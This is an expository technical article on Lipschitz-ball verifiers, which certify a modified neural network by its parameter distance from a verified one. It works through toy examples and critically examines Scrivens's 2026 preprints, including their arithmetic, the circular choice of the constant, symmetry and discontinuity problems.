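# Lipschitz-ball verifiers: certifying a modified neural network by its distance from a verified one

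## What it means to certify a change to a neural network

A Lipschitz-ball verifier is a test for changes to a neural network. It starts from a network already shown to be safe, measures how far the changed network's parameters are from the original's, and accepts the change if the distance is below a fixed limit. The test does not require running the changed network. "Lipschitz" in the name refers to a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast one quantity can change as another changes, and "ball" is the mathematical term for the set of all points within a given distance of a centre. Arsenios Scrivens introduced the method under this name in two preprints of March 2026, though most of its components are older.

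Measuring the distance between two networks requires treating each network as a point. A network's parameters (θ) are the numbers set during training. Listed in order, they form a vector with d entries, which is a point in d-dimensional space. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) mostly uses a small controller that steers a simulated robot across a square, 20 units on each side, containing three round obstacles. The controller has 12 internal units, with 48 weights from the inputs, 144 weights among the units and 24 weights to the outputs. Each unit also has a bias and a time constant, so d is 240. Any other choice of those 240 numbers gives another controller, good or bad, at another point in the same space.

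A modification moves a network from one point in parameter space to another. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, write it as θ' = θ + u, where u is the vector of changes. These changes may come from one step of ordinary training, a whole round of fine-tuning or a random perturbation, and a certificate that depends only on the end point covers all of them. The scheme does not cover a change of architecture, because a network with an extra layer has more parameters and so is not a point in the same space.

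### The terms, on a network with one parameter

Take the smallest network imaginable, which multiplies its input x by a single parameter w. Suppose that w = 0.5 is the setting somebody has verified, that the network will only ever meet the inputs 2 and 10, and that safety means an output below 6. (The example is invented, and so is its arithmetic.)

The *operating domain* (D) is the fixed set of scenarios that the safety claim covers, here the two inputs. The *verified model* (θ0) is the setting w = 0.5. Its largest output on D is 5, one unit below the limit, so its *safety margin* (m), the distance from a violation, is 1. For the robot, the margin is the smallest gap between its path and any obstacle. Scrivens searched 5,000 random controllers for a safe one to start from, and the best had a margin of 0.326.

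The *norm* of a vector u, written ‖u‖, is its length. It turns a list of changes into one number, so a step of 3 in one parameter and 4 in another has norm 5. A *ball* of radius r around θ0 contains every network whose difference from θ0 has a norm below r. For the toy network, a ball of radius 0.1 is the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. Small changes add up across many parameters, so moving each of the robot controller's 240 parameters by 0.01 makes a step of norm about 0.155 (own arithmetic).

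A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if the distance between any two outputs is at most L times the distance between their inputs. This definition, from the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), works for any two spaces in which distance can be measured. The *parameter-space Lipschitz constant* is the Lipschitz constant of the function from parameters to behaviour. In the toy network it is 10, since moving w by 0.01 moves the output by 0.1 at x = 10 and by less at x = 2. Any number above 10 is also a valid but more cautious bound. The *ball radius* (r) is the margin divided by this constant, here 1/10. At the edge of the resulting interval, w = 0.6, the output reaches the forbidden value of 6.

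Two procedures can judge whether a change is safe. The *oracle* takes more computation, and everyone agrees to treat its verdict as the truth. For the robot, Scrivens simulates 15 trajectories of 200 steps each and checks for a collision. The *gate* takes less computation and accepts or rejects each modification as it arrives. For the toy network, the gate is the rule "accept w if it differs from 0.5 by less than 0.1". A gate is *sound* if everything it accepts is safe, so that its false acceptance rate (δ), the share of unsafe modifications it accepts, is zero. The toy gate is sound, even though it rejects w = 0.3, which is safe. A gate that rejected every change would also be sound. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that a procedure that never alters the model likewise trivially satisfies their own definition of a safe update. Evaluating a gate therefore also requires its true positive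 rate (TPR), the share of safe modifications it accepts.

Certification is relative to the oracle. In a later experiment on a language model, Scrivens uses an oracle of ten adversarial prompts and concedes that such an oracle can validate the mechanism but cannot establish that the model is safe for production use.

### Nearby inputs and nearby networks

Much of the literature on certified neural networks concerns whether a fixed network gives the same answer for every image within a distance ε of a given image. Verification tools such as Reluplex and α-β-CROWN address questions of this kind. The Lipschitz-ball verifier instead varies the network and keeps the scenarios fixed, checking whether all networks within a distance r of θ0 behave safely on every scenario in D. Scrivens calls the two problems input-space and parameter-space verification and regards them as complementary, though only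 the second bears on a modified network.

The two are easy to confuse because both come with a Lipschitz constant, but the constants are unrelated. In the toy network, moving the input by one unit moves the output by 0.5, so the input-space constant is 0.5, while the parameter-space constant is 10. A network can be stable under input noise and very sensitive to changes in its weights, or the reverse, so a published constant of one kind can't be used in place of the other.

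The constant of 10 also depended on D, and adding the input 20 to the domain doubles it. The verified model itself then gives an output of 10 on that input, well over the limit, so there is no margin left to divide. A parameter-space certificate covers only the scenarios in D, and a change that is harmless on all of them may have any effect outside D.

Brau and colleagues point out that an input-space certificate covers only the stability of an answer and gives no evidence that the answer is right. When a classifier mislabels an image by a wide margin, the certificate guarantees the same wrong label for all the neighbouring images. The parameter-space ball is slightly better in this respect because its centre is a model that somebody has checked against a safety property, but any mistake in that check carries over to the whole ball.

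Scrivens also compares computing time. Input-space tools take time polynomial in the size of the network for each property, while the ball needs one norm calculation per modification, which takes time proportional to d. The comparison is not quite like for like, because it leaves out the work of finding the margin and the Lipschitz constant, which the ball method needs first.

### Why anyone wants a cheap check

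An updated model is, strictly speaking, a new and unverified model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that, without a guarantee given in advance, it cannot be used in a safety-critical setting until somebody has completely re-evaluated it. They add that this is often impractical because it takes too much computing or time, or requires training data that is no longer accessible. Developers also cannot assume that small, well-meant updates are harmless. Earlier work reviewed in the same paper found that fine-tuning weakens a language model's safeguards even when the user has no bad intent.

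Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network, a common type, keeps its answer throughout a ball of inputs is NP-complete, so in practice no known exact method stays fast as networks grow. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) notes that this computationally intensive complete verification must be repeated for each new network, including one that engineers fine-tuned to repair a fault.

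Scrivens reports that on the robot controller the oracle takes 410 milliseconds per check and the norm test takes 0.01 milliseconds, and gives the speed-up as 20,476 times. (Dividing the first time by the second gives 41,000, so one of the printed figures must be wrong.) The controller does need some check, because only about 19% of the random changes Scrivens applied to a safe version left it safe. But five hundred oracle calls at 410 milliseconds each take under three and a half minutes, so a faster test isn't needed there. The practical case for the gate depends on systems whose evaluation takes hours or days.

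It also rests on systems that produce changes faster than people can examine them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that Claude now writes 80% of its code and that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A Lipschitz ball certifies changes to parameters rather than code, so it would not relieve that bottleneck, but the imbalance between proposing and checking changes is the same. Some researchers already build systems around this imbalance. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, describes an agent that may alter only a small adapter and some surrounding software, while the base model stays frozen. Each alteration must pass through a gate that issues a certificate against a fixed error budget. Unlike a sound gate in the sense used above, which allows no error,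 Sengupta's gate allows a limited amount over time.

### Where the idea comes from

The inequality dates from 1864, when the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz used a form of it in a study of Fourier series. Its use in machine learning began with adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network gets wrong after changes too small for a person to see. Brau and colleagues recount how Szegedy and co-workers, who named the phenomenon, tried to explain it by treating the network as a chain of operations and bounding how much each could amplify a disturbance, but the bounds were very large.

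Later researchers used this explanation to certify classifiers against changes to their inputs. For a classifier built to have a known Lipschitz constant, they divide the margin, which is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up, by that constant and by √2 (for Euclidean distance). The result is a radius within which no change to the input can change the answer. Computing the margin takes one run of the network. The Lipschitz-ball verifier also divides a margin by a rate of change, but it considers changes to the parameters instead of the input.

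A second source is safe exploration, which means tuning a controller on a real machine without ever trying a dangerous setting. Methods such as SafeOpt begin with settings known to be safe and enlarge that set step by step using a statistical model. Scrivens notes that their guarantees hold with a stated probability, whereas the ball's guarantee is deterministic, provided the constant is right.

One way to certify a modified network is to reuse the original network's proof. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) considers networks for automated driving that engineers keep fine-tuning after the first verification, at a learning rate so small (0.001, say) that the parameters barely change. One kind of safety proof provides, for every layer, a set that contains all the values the layer can produce. After fine-tuning, one can pass the previous layer's old set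 through the new layer and check whether the result still fits inside that layer's old set. If it fits at every layer, the old proof holds for the new network. In 2023, Ugare and colleagues presented IVAN, a verifier that splits a hard problem into smaller ones and uses the similarity between the proofs for a network and its update, which behave alike on most inputs. Both approaches reduce the work of re-verification, but every new network still requires some.

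The remaining step is to certify a whole region of parameter space beforehand, so that a later update only has to land inside it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did this before Scrivens, in a framework published in December 2025. Their framework computes a region in which every parameter vector meets the specification, then pulls each proposed update back into that region. They name InterContiNet, an algorithm that looks for a safe interval for each parameter, as a predecessor. The related-work section of *Empirical Validation* discusses input-space verifiers and safe exploration but mentions neither InterContiNet nor the December 2025 framework.

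The two preprints of March 2026 add the name, the especially simple shape of the region, and a sweeping claim about the alternatives. One is a theory paper that states the construction and proves it sound; the other, *Empirical Validation*, reports the experiments. The soundness proof takes about three lines and uses only the Lipschitz inequality and the definition of the margin, and the theory paper describes the tools as standard. Scrivens claims that gates which learn to recognise unsafe changes cannot keep their total risk bounded while accepting useful changes forever, and that the ball can. As evidence, Scrivens reports that 18 learned gates failed and that the ball accepted no unsafe network in soundness tests on controllers with 84 to 17,408 parameters, where the Lipschitz constants came from proofs. For a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, Scrivens makes the claim conditional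 on an estimated Lipschitz constant being a true upper bound.

Both papers are single-author preprints, released before peer review. As of October 2026, there seems to be no review, replication or critique of either by another researcher. Floyd's *Most Verification Is Just Bigger Classification*, the only essay that discusses the work at any length, repeats the conclusion about learned gates without testing it. It also uses "verification" more loosely, to mean any procedure that leaves evidence a third party can inspect. The two preprints don't provide independent support for each other, because the experimental paper takes its theorems from the theory paper, which refers to the experimental paper for its validation.

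## The acceptance test and how many changes it lets through

Certifying modifications with a Lipschitz ball takes five steps. The first four happen once per ball, and only the fifth happens for each modification.

1. Run the oracle on a network θ0 and confirm that it is safe in every scenario of the operating domain D.
2. Measure the safety margin m, the closest that θ0 comes to a violation in any of those scenarios.
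3. Find a number L such that moving the parameters a distance s away from θ0 never changes the behaviour by more than L times s, in any scenario.
4. Set the ball radius r = m/L.
5. For each proposed network θ, compute the distance ‖θ − θ0‖ and accept θ if it is below r.

The third step, finding L, is the hard one. L can come from a proof or from trial perturbations. A safe value is easy to find if it can be enormous, but a large L makes the ball tiny. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes both problems in SafeOpt, a method for tuning machines without trying dangerous settings. The constant is critical to safety but typically unknown, and its worst-case value is usually too large to let the set of settings known to be safe expand much. The proof below assumes that L is correct.

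### Why everything inside the ball is safe

Suppose the robot that has to avoid obstacles runs the same scenario twice, once with the verified controller θ0 and once with a modified controller θ that the gate has accepted. Let x₀(t) and x(t) be its positions at time t in the two runs, and let q be any point of an obstacle.

- By the definition of L, the two positions differ by at most L‖θ − θ0‖.
- The gate accepted θ, so ‖θ − θ0‖ < r, and therefore L‖θ − θ0‖ < L·r = m.
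- By the definition of the margin, x₀(t) is at least m away from q.
- The triangle inequality says that a detour is never shorter than the direct way. Going from x₀(t) to q directly is thus no longer than going through x(t): |x₀(t) − q| ≤ |x₀(t) − x(t)| + |x(t) − q|.
- Rearranging gives |x(t) − q| ≥ |x₀(t) − q| − |x₀(t) − x(t)| ≥ m − L‖θ − θ0‖ > 0.

The modified robot therefore never touches q. Since the argument holds for every moment, obstacle point and scenario in D, θ is safe on all of D.

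The last line also shows that an accepted network keeps a margin of at least m − L‖θ − θ0‖, so a change that goes halfway to the edge of the ball leaves at least half the margin. The proof doesn't depend on who made the change or on its direction, so even someone who deliberately picked the worst network inside the ball would get a safe one, provided that L is right.

The margin and the change in behaviour must be in the same units, which takes some care when the behaviour isn't a position in space. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove a version for classifiers, which give each class a score and choose the highest. Their margin m is the gap between the correct class's score and the runner-up's. If the list of scores moves a distance s, the gap can shrink by at most √2·s, which happens when the correct class loses s/√2 and the runner-up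 gains s/√2. Any change to the parameters that alters the chosen class must therefore have a norm of at least m/(√2·L). The same √2 appears in certificates against changes to the input.

Evans and Tanner derived their theorem while studying how much a network can be compressed, and published it at the peer-reviewed International Conference on Machine Learning. The inequality behind the ball therefore has support outside Scrivens's two preprints, although that support does not extend to Scrivens's experiments. The theorem covers one input at a time, so for a domain of many inputs, one can compute a radius for each and take the smallest. This radius is at least the smallest margin divided by the largest constant, and it is larger whenever the input with the smallest margin is not the most sensitive one.

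SafeOpt applied similar reasoning in 2015. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), it assumes that an unknown function f has a known Lipschitz constant L, and that f is known to be at or above a threshold h at a few inputs. If f exceeds h by some amount at one input, it stays at or above h at every input within a distance of that amount divided by L. The inputs can be controller settings, which *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) screened for a four-rotor drone. However, that work didn't use the Lipschitz constant, and tried only settings that were very likely to perform above the threshold according to a statistical model.

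### A network with two parameters

A network with two parameters, invented and worked out for this report, is small enough to draw, and its whole safe region is known. Its output is θ·x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where x is the input and θ is the vector of parameters. The domain D contains every input x of length at most 1, and an output of 1 or more is a violation.

For a given θ, the largest output is the length of θ, reached when x points the same way as θ. So the safe networks are exactly the points inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The verified network is θ0 = (0.6, 0), whose largest output is 0.6, so m = 0.4. Changing the parameters by u changes the output by u·x, which is at most ‖u‖ because x has length at most 1, so L = 1. The ball radius is 0.4/1 = 0.4.

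| Proposed network | Distance from θ0 | Verdict | Largest output | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.28 | accept | 0.82 | yes |
| (0.9, 0.5) | 0.58 | reject | 1.03 | no |
| (0, 0.9) | 1.08 | reject | 0.90 | yes |

The gate rejects the network (0, 0.9) even though it is safe. This network is almost twice as far from θ0 as the unsafe network (0.9, 0.5), so even among rejected networks, greater distance does not mean greater danger. A rejection means only that the network is outside the certified ball. It doesn't show whether the network is safe, so whoever runs the gate can discard it or send it to the oracle.

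A better value of L would not help here, because the ball already touches the edge of the safe region at (1, 0) and any larger ball around the same centre would include unsafe networks. Yet the ball covers only 16% of the safe region's area (0.4² divided by 1²). The test rejects the other 84% because it describes the region by a single distance from one point. With the looser but still valid bound L = 2, the ball would shrink to a radius of 0.2 and cover only 4%.

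### The ball around the robot controller

Nobody can draw the safe region for the 240-parameter controller, so Scrivens relied on simulation. The verified controller had a margin of 0.3260 over 100 fixed pairs of start and target positions. Scrivens estimated L at 44.57 from 300 trial perturbations, which includes a safety factor of 2.5. The radius is 0.3260/44.57 = 0.00731.

The ball is small. A change to a single parameter can be as large as 0.0073, but a change spread evenly over all 240 parameters can move each one by only about 0.0005 (own arithmetic).

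Scrivens then drew 200 random controllers from inside the ball, and the oracle found all 200 safe. This agrees with the certificate but is a weak test of it. If 1.5% of the ball were unsafe, 200 draws would still miss the unsafe part about one time in twenty (own arithmetic). Random draws could also easily miss a single dangerous direction, because in 240 dimensions a random step typically moves only about 6% of its length along any particular direction. The appendix mentions 100 further controllers from outside the ball but not how many were safe, which would have shown how cautious the radius is.

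The gate then accepted all 500 proposed changes, and the oracle found none of them unsafe. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds gave the same result. But these quick checks required computation beforehand. If each of the 300 trial perturbations used to estimate L took as much computation as one oracle call, the estimate offset 300 of the 500 calls that the gate saved (own arithmetic), not counting the search for a safe controller.

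### How likely a random change is to pass

Whether a 100% acceptance rate is impressive depends on the size of the changes. Scrivens generated them by adding independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each parameter. We can calculate the exact probability that such a change passes.

Write the change as u = (u₁, …, u_d). The gate accepts it if ‖u‖ < r, which is the same as

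u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d² < r².

Dividing both sides by σ² turns each uᵢ/σ into a standard Gaussian number, with standard deviation 1. The sum of the squares of d independent standard Gaussian numbers follows a well-known distribution, chi-squared with d degrees of freedom. Hence

P(accept) = P(χ²_d < r²/σ²).

The chi-squared distribution has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). For d = 240 these are 240 and about 22, so the sum is nearly always within about a fifth of its mean. The length of the change is σ times the square root of that sum, so it varies proportionally even less. Almost every random change therefore has a length close to σ√d, and much shorter changes practically never occur.

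The gate therefore accepts nearly all random changes when σ√d is clearly below r and almost none when it is clearly above r, with the crossover near σ = r/√d. If the radius stays fixed and the number of parameters quadruples, random changes must be half as large to be accepted equally often. The same scaling applies to any update that moves all the parameters by a similar amount s, since its norm is about s√d.

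The table applies the formula to the robot controller, with r = 0.00731 (own arithmetic).

| σ | Typical length of a change | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00033 | 0.0051 | practically 100% |
| 0.00045 | 0.0070 | 86% |
| 0.00047 | 0.0073 | about half |
| 0.00050 | 0.0077 | 11% |
| 0.00055 | 0.0085 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.155 | about 10⁻²⁶⁸ |

All 500 changes passed in the run at σ = 0.00033, as expected, since the formula gives a negligible chance of even one rejection there. But an appendix to the same preprint reports "∼50% acceptance" at σ = 0.00033, which can't be right for this ball. Half of the changes pass at σ = r/√d = 0.00047, so the appendix seems to list the wrong σ for 50% acceptance.

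The other experiments support the formula. Scrivens tested controllers for two bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo, a jointed arm (496 parameters) and a three-link swimmer (1,408 parameters), where "safe" means an average reward above a threshold. Scrivens set σ to r/√d in both cases, and the gate accepted 107 of 200 changes for the arm and 105 of 200 for the swimmer. The formula gives about 51%, or 102 of 200, and both counts are within the random variation expected from 200 draws.

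The σ that Scrivens lists for each controller is its estimated radius divided by √d, so σ would fall as d to the power −0.5 even if every controller had the same estimated radius. Across seven controllers with 84 to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens finds that the required σ falls as d to the power −0.54, and presents this as an empirical scaling law close to the theoretical −0.5. Only the remaining −0.04 reflects something measured, which is that the estimated radii get slightly smaller in larger networks.

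All 500 changes were accepted, so each must have started from the verified controller rather than from the previous change. If the changes had built on one another while the ball stayed fixed, the typical distance from the centre after k independent random steps would have been 0.0051 × √k. That exceeds 0.00731 by the third step (own arithmetic), so rejections would have followed at once. Scrivens calls the run "ball-gated self-improvement", but no improvement can have accumulated, because every trial started from the same controller.

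At σ = 0.01, the value used in most of the experiments with learned gates, the ball accepts no changes, although about 19% of changes of that size leave the controller safe. Scrivens reports a 200-step comparison, with a slightly different margin, in which the ball accepted no safe changes. Its true positive rate at this σ is therefore effectively zero.

This makes the reported false acceptance rate hard to interpret. Measuring that rate requires some unsafe changes, and at σ = 0.00033 there were none among the 500. At σ = 0.01 many were unsafe, but the gate rejected all the safe ones too. The gate sorts changes by length, and nearly all the changes in each run had the same length, so the runs on this controller didn't show whether it can separate safe changes from unsafe ones. The claim that no unsafe network gets through depends on the proof and the value of L, and these runs add little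 evidence for it.

### How much one ball can improve a network

Changes don't have to be random. A search that estimates which direction improves performance can use the whole radius in that direction instead of spreading it over 240 directions. Scrivens tried this with a 200-step search. At each step, it made ten tiny trial changes to estimate which direction raised the performance score fastest, then moved that way. Over five seeds, the score rose from 0.2287 to an average of 0.2355, a gain of 2.95%.

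The gate accepted all 200 steps, but it could hardly have rejected any, because whenever a proposal went too far, the program pulled it back to 95% of the radius. The search ended exactly at that limit, 0.0383 from the centre, which implies a radius of about 0.040, more than five times the earlier ball's 0.00731 (own arithmetic). The search therefore used a different ball, and its domain had 50 scenarios instead of 100. Scrivens does not give the margin or the constant used to calculate the larger radius. If the gain is proportional to the distance travelled, the same search in the smaller ball would have gained about half a percent.

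Some limit of this kind is unavoidable. The first two lines of the soundness proof show that an accepted controller keeps the robot within m of its original path at every moment. For the first controller, m is 0.326 units in a square 20 units wide, so the inequality that rules out a collision also rules out any large improvement in the path.

For instance, no controller in the ball can send the robot round the other side of an obstacle, even if that route is shorter. At each moment, the new position is less than m from the old one, while the obstacle is at least m from the old one, so the obstacle can never come between them.

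A small change in behaviour can still raise the score a lot if the score depends on a threshold, such as stopping just inside a target instead of just outside. But if the score varies smoothly with the path, one ball allows only a modest gain, however many steps the search takes. Larger gains then require verifying a network near the edge of the ball and drawing a new ball around it.

### Identical behaviour at a great distance

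The proof shows that nearby networks behave alike, but networks that behave identically can still be far apart. Each unit in a hidden layer computes something from the input, and the network adds up the units' contributions. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes the layer's output as a sum over units j of aⱼσ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where wⱼ and bⱼ are the unit's incoming weights and bias, aⱼ holds its outgoing weights, and σ here is its response function. The order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter, so swapping two units together with all their weights and biases moves the network to another point in parameter space without changing its output.

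Suppose one unit has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, and another has 3 and −1. The parameters are (1, 2, 3, −1) in one order and (3, −1, 1, 2) in the other. Both lists describe the same network, but the distance between them is √26, about 5.1 (own arithmetic). In general, swapping two units moves the parameters by √2 times the distance between the units' lists of weights. For a swap to stay inside the robot controller's ball, the two units' input weights, output weights, biases and time constants, taken together, would have to be within 0.0052 of each other.

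A layer of n units can be reordered in n! ways without changing the network's output, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out, and this holds for any response function. The robot controller's 12 units have 479,001,600 orderings. Because these units use tanh, reversing the sign of everything entering and leaving a unit also leaves the output unchanged, an operation listed in the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025). If the controller's internal state starts at zero, the two operations together give it about two trillion exact copies (own arithmetic). The gate certifies the original and rejects practically all the others, although they all steer the robot along the same path with the same margin.

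A network built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, has infinitely many copies with different weights but the same output. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α produces such a copy. This rescaling doesn't work for tanh units. Zhao and colleagues show that something similar is possible in the attention layers of language models, where one can multiply one weight matrix by any invertible matrix and undo the effect in another.

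Rescaling changes the size of the ball as well as the distance to it, so how much a certificate covers depends partly on which of several equivalent sets of weights the network uses. Take a single ReLU unit without a bias, with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a, on inputs x between 0 and 1. For positive w its output is a·w·x, and small changes in the parameters change the output at a rate of at most √(a² + w²). This bound is about 1.4 when a = w = 1 and about 10 when w = 10 and a = 0.1, although the two networks compute the same function and have the same margin. Near its centre, the second network needs a Lipschitz constant about seven times as large, so any ball around it has to be correspondingly smaller (own arithmetic).

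One could partly fix this by rearranging the units of a proposed network to match θ0 as closely as possible before measuring the distance. That would be sound, since rearranging doesn't change what the network computes, but finding the best arrangement takes more computation than a norm. The problem hardly arises in ordinary fine-tuning, because training starts from θ0 and small updates leave each unit in its place. But a network trained from scratch may behave just like the verified one and still lie far outside the ball.

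The test cannot handle a change of architecture, even one that leaves behaviour unchanged. Adding a thirteenth unit to the robot controller raises the number of parameters from 240 to 273, but if all the new unit's outgoing weights are zero, the controller behaves exactly as before. One can rewrite the verified controller as a 273-parameter network with an idle unit and measure distance from that network. The margin stays the same, but the old constant L does not cover changes to the 33 new parameters, so someone has to find a new L before the test can accept anything.

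## What has to vary smoothly for the certificate to hold

The soundness proof is only a few lines long because it relies heavily on five assumptions. L must be a valid bound everywhere in the ball. The safety score must change gradually as the parameters change, and the environment must respond gradually to what the network does. D must contain every scenario the guarantee is meant to cover. The network must compute with exact real numbers. If one of these assumptions fails, the gate keeps accepting modifications as before, because it measures only distance.

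### A ball whose size depends on the bound

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) requires the paths of a modified controller θ and the verified controller θ0 to differ by at most L‖θ − θ0‖, but does not state for which θ this has to hold. For many networks no finite L would work for every θ, because weights in successive layers multiply, which makes the output grow faster and faster as the weights grow. For these networks, L can only be a bound within the ball. But the ball's radius is m/L, so L has to be known before the ball used to compute it can be set.

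Ignoring this circularity can produce a false certificate. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by a weight w, feeds the result back in and multiplies by w again, so an input of 1 gives an output of w². If w = 1 is the verified setting and an output of 3 or more is a violation, then m = 2. Using the slope of w² at w = 1, which is 2, as L gives a radius of 2/2 = 1. But w = 1.9 lies inside this ball and gives an output of 3.61.

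The repair is to choose a trial radius R first. Find a bound L that holds for all networks within R of θ0, then set

r = the smaller of R and m/L.

Every network within r of θ0 is then also within R, where L is valid, so the soundness proof holds. In the example, the slope at w is 2w, so its largest value in the trial ball is 2(1 + R). The table shows the result for several trial radii, calculated for this report.

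| Trial radius R | Bound L on the trial ball | m/L | Certified radius r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 3.0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.62 | 3.24 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1.00 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.00 | 6.0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If R is too small, it limits the certified radius r, and if it is too large, the trial ball includes steep regions that increase L. Every R gives a sound certificate, so one can try several values and keep the largest r. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) uses the same method for changes to a classifier's input.

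The example also involves three constants that are easy to confuse. The *pointwise* constant is the slope at θ0, here 2. The *local* constant is the smallest valid bound for all pairs of networks in a given region, here 2(1 + R). The *global* constant is the smallest valid bound for all pairs of networks, and it does not exist here because the slope 2w grows without limit. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give the rule behind the table in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. For a differentiable function with one output, on a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points, the smallest valid constant is the length of the largest gradient.

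*Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) uses "the Lipschitz constant" only for the smallest valid number and calls anything larger an upper bound, while other authors call any valid number a Lipschitz constant. The ball verifier can use any upper bound, but a local one is usually much smaller than a global one. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out that a standard global bound for changes to the input grows exponentially with a network's depth, although the gradients in a particular region may be far smaller.

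The proof needs even less than a local constant. It compares each modified network only with θ0, not with other modified networks, so it is enough to bound the slopes of straight lines from the centre. In the example, the slope of such a line is (w² − 1)/(w − 1) = w + 1, which is at most 2 + R within radius R. The best certified radius is then √3 − 1 ≈ 0.73, which is exactly the distance from the centre to the first unsafe weight, √3 (own arithmetic).

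Scrivens's proofs for the robot controllers don't show that bounds computed at the centre of the ball hold throughout it. One printed formula multiplies the size of the output weights by an exponential in the size of the recurrent weights, and takes both sizes from the unmodified network. Other networks in the ball may have slightly larger weights. With a trial radius of 0.001 and a four-second run, allowing for this increases the exponential by only about 0.4% (own arithmetic). The tighter of the two bounds tracks how an infinitesimal change in each parameter spreads along the verified path. This gives a pointwise constant, and the appendix contains no argument that extends it to the whole ball. Scrivens puts this bound at 13 times more than necessary, so it probably holds throughout so small a ball, but that falls short of the unconditional guarantee claimed in the preprint.

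In another experiment, on the language model GPT-2, Scrivens reports a margin m of 16.31, an L of 0.168 and a radius of 2.53, printed as m/L. The quotient is actually 97 (own arithmetic). The 2.53 comes from a cap at half the norm of θ0, which is also the largest distance at which Scrivens tested perturbations. The cap therefore serves as the trial radius R and keeps the ball within the region where there is any evidence about L, though that evidence is a sampled estimate.

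### Safety scores that jump

L limits how fast the safety score changes, so the score must have a finite rate of change. Distance to an obstacle meets this requirement, because if the robot's position moves by s, its distance from any obstacle changes by at most s. The margin is the smallest such distance over all moments and scenarios, so if no position moves by more than s, the margin also changes by at most s. *Full error analysis for the training of deep neural networks* (2019) proves the basic step, that min(x, a) and min(y, a) never differ by more than x and y do, for any fixed number a. The score in the GPT-2 experiment is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a given text and is also continuous.

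A score that counts successes does not vary smoothly. Suppose safety is the share of ten harmful prompts that a language model refuses, much like the ten-prompt oracle in Scrivens's largest experiment. The share can only be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, so as the parameters move along a line, it stays constant until one answer flips and then jumps by 0.1. Two networks 0.001 apart on either side of the jump require an L of at least 100, and two that are a millionth apart require at least 100,000. Since there is always a closer pair, no finite L is valid across the jump.

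The slope is zero between jumps, so trial perturbations that miss every jump suggest that L is close to zero and the ball is very large.

Accuracy on a test set has the same defect. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues get round it by replacing accuracy with "soft accuracy" while they search for a safe region. Soft accuracy is the average probability that the model gives to the right class, and it varies smoothly. The final certificate is still about true accuracy. To obtain it, they bound the network's outputs over the whole region, one input at a time, and work out the lowest accuracy that those bounds allow.

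The same approach works for a single token, the unit of text (a word or part of one) that a language model produces at each step. Before choosing, the model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. If the model always picks the token with the highest logit, that token's lead over the runner-up can serve as the margin, just as the correct class's lead does for a classifier, for instance in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018). Say that a refusal begins with a token whose logit is 12, that the runner-up has 9, and that no logit changes by more than 100 per unit of parameter change. The lead of 3 can then shrink by at most 200 per unit, so within a radius of 3/200 = 0.015 the model still picks the same token. (The numbers are invented.)

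A whole answer is harder to certify because each token depends on the ones before it. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny parameter change can switch which one the model picks. The original and modified networks then continue from different texts, so the size of the parameter change does not limit how much their answers can differ. For example, an answer that began as a refusal may go on to comply.

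One can still certify the answer by recording the lead at every token and using the smallest. Any network in the resulting ball picks the same first token, so it receives the same text before choosing the second, and so on to the end. But ten 200-token answers have 2,000 leads, and a single near-tie shrinks the ball to almost nothing. If the leads ranged evenly from 0 to 10, the smallest would typically be about 0.005 (own arithmetic). The ball also guarantees much more than safety, because it keeps all ten answers the same word for word and so excludes a network that refuses in different words.

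Many deployed models instead draw each token at random, with probabilities computed from the logits by the softmax function. Softmax is smooth, and Luo and colleagues prove that its Lipschitz constant is 1/2, correcting the value of 1 in earlier literature. The probability of an unsafe answer is therefore a continuous function of the parameters. If a modification shifts at most a share s of the probability at each token, it shifts at most 200s over an answer of 200 tokens. This probability is a legitimate score, but computing it exactly requires a sum over every possible answer, so in practice one has to estimate the margin by generating many answers.

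### Contact and collision

The environment comes between a controller's output and its safety score, and it can add jumps of its own. In Scrivens's obstacle course, a force accelerates a mass against friction, and the limit on that force can bring two outputs closer together but never push them further apart. The robot's path therefore varies smoothly with the parameters, at least until the robot touches something, which already counts as a failure.

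Contact can't be left out of tasks such as walking or grasping. A small puck sliding towards the end of a wall may just miss it, but a tiny sideways shift in its starting position can make it hit the wall and bounce back. Its later position therefore jumps as its starting position varies, so no finite L covers both cases.

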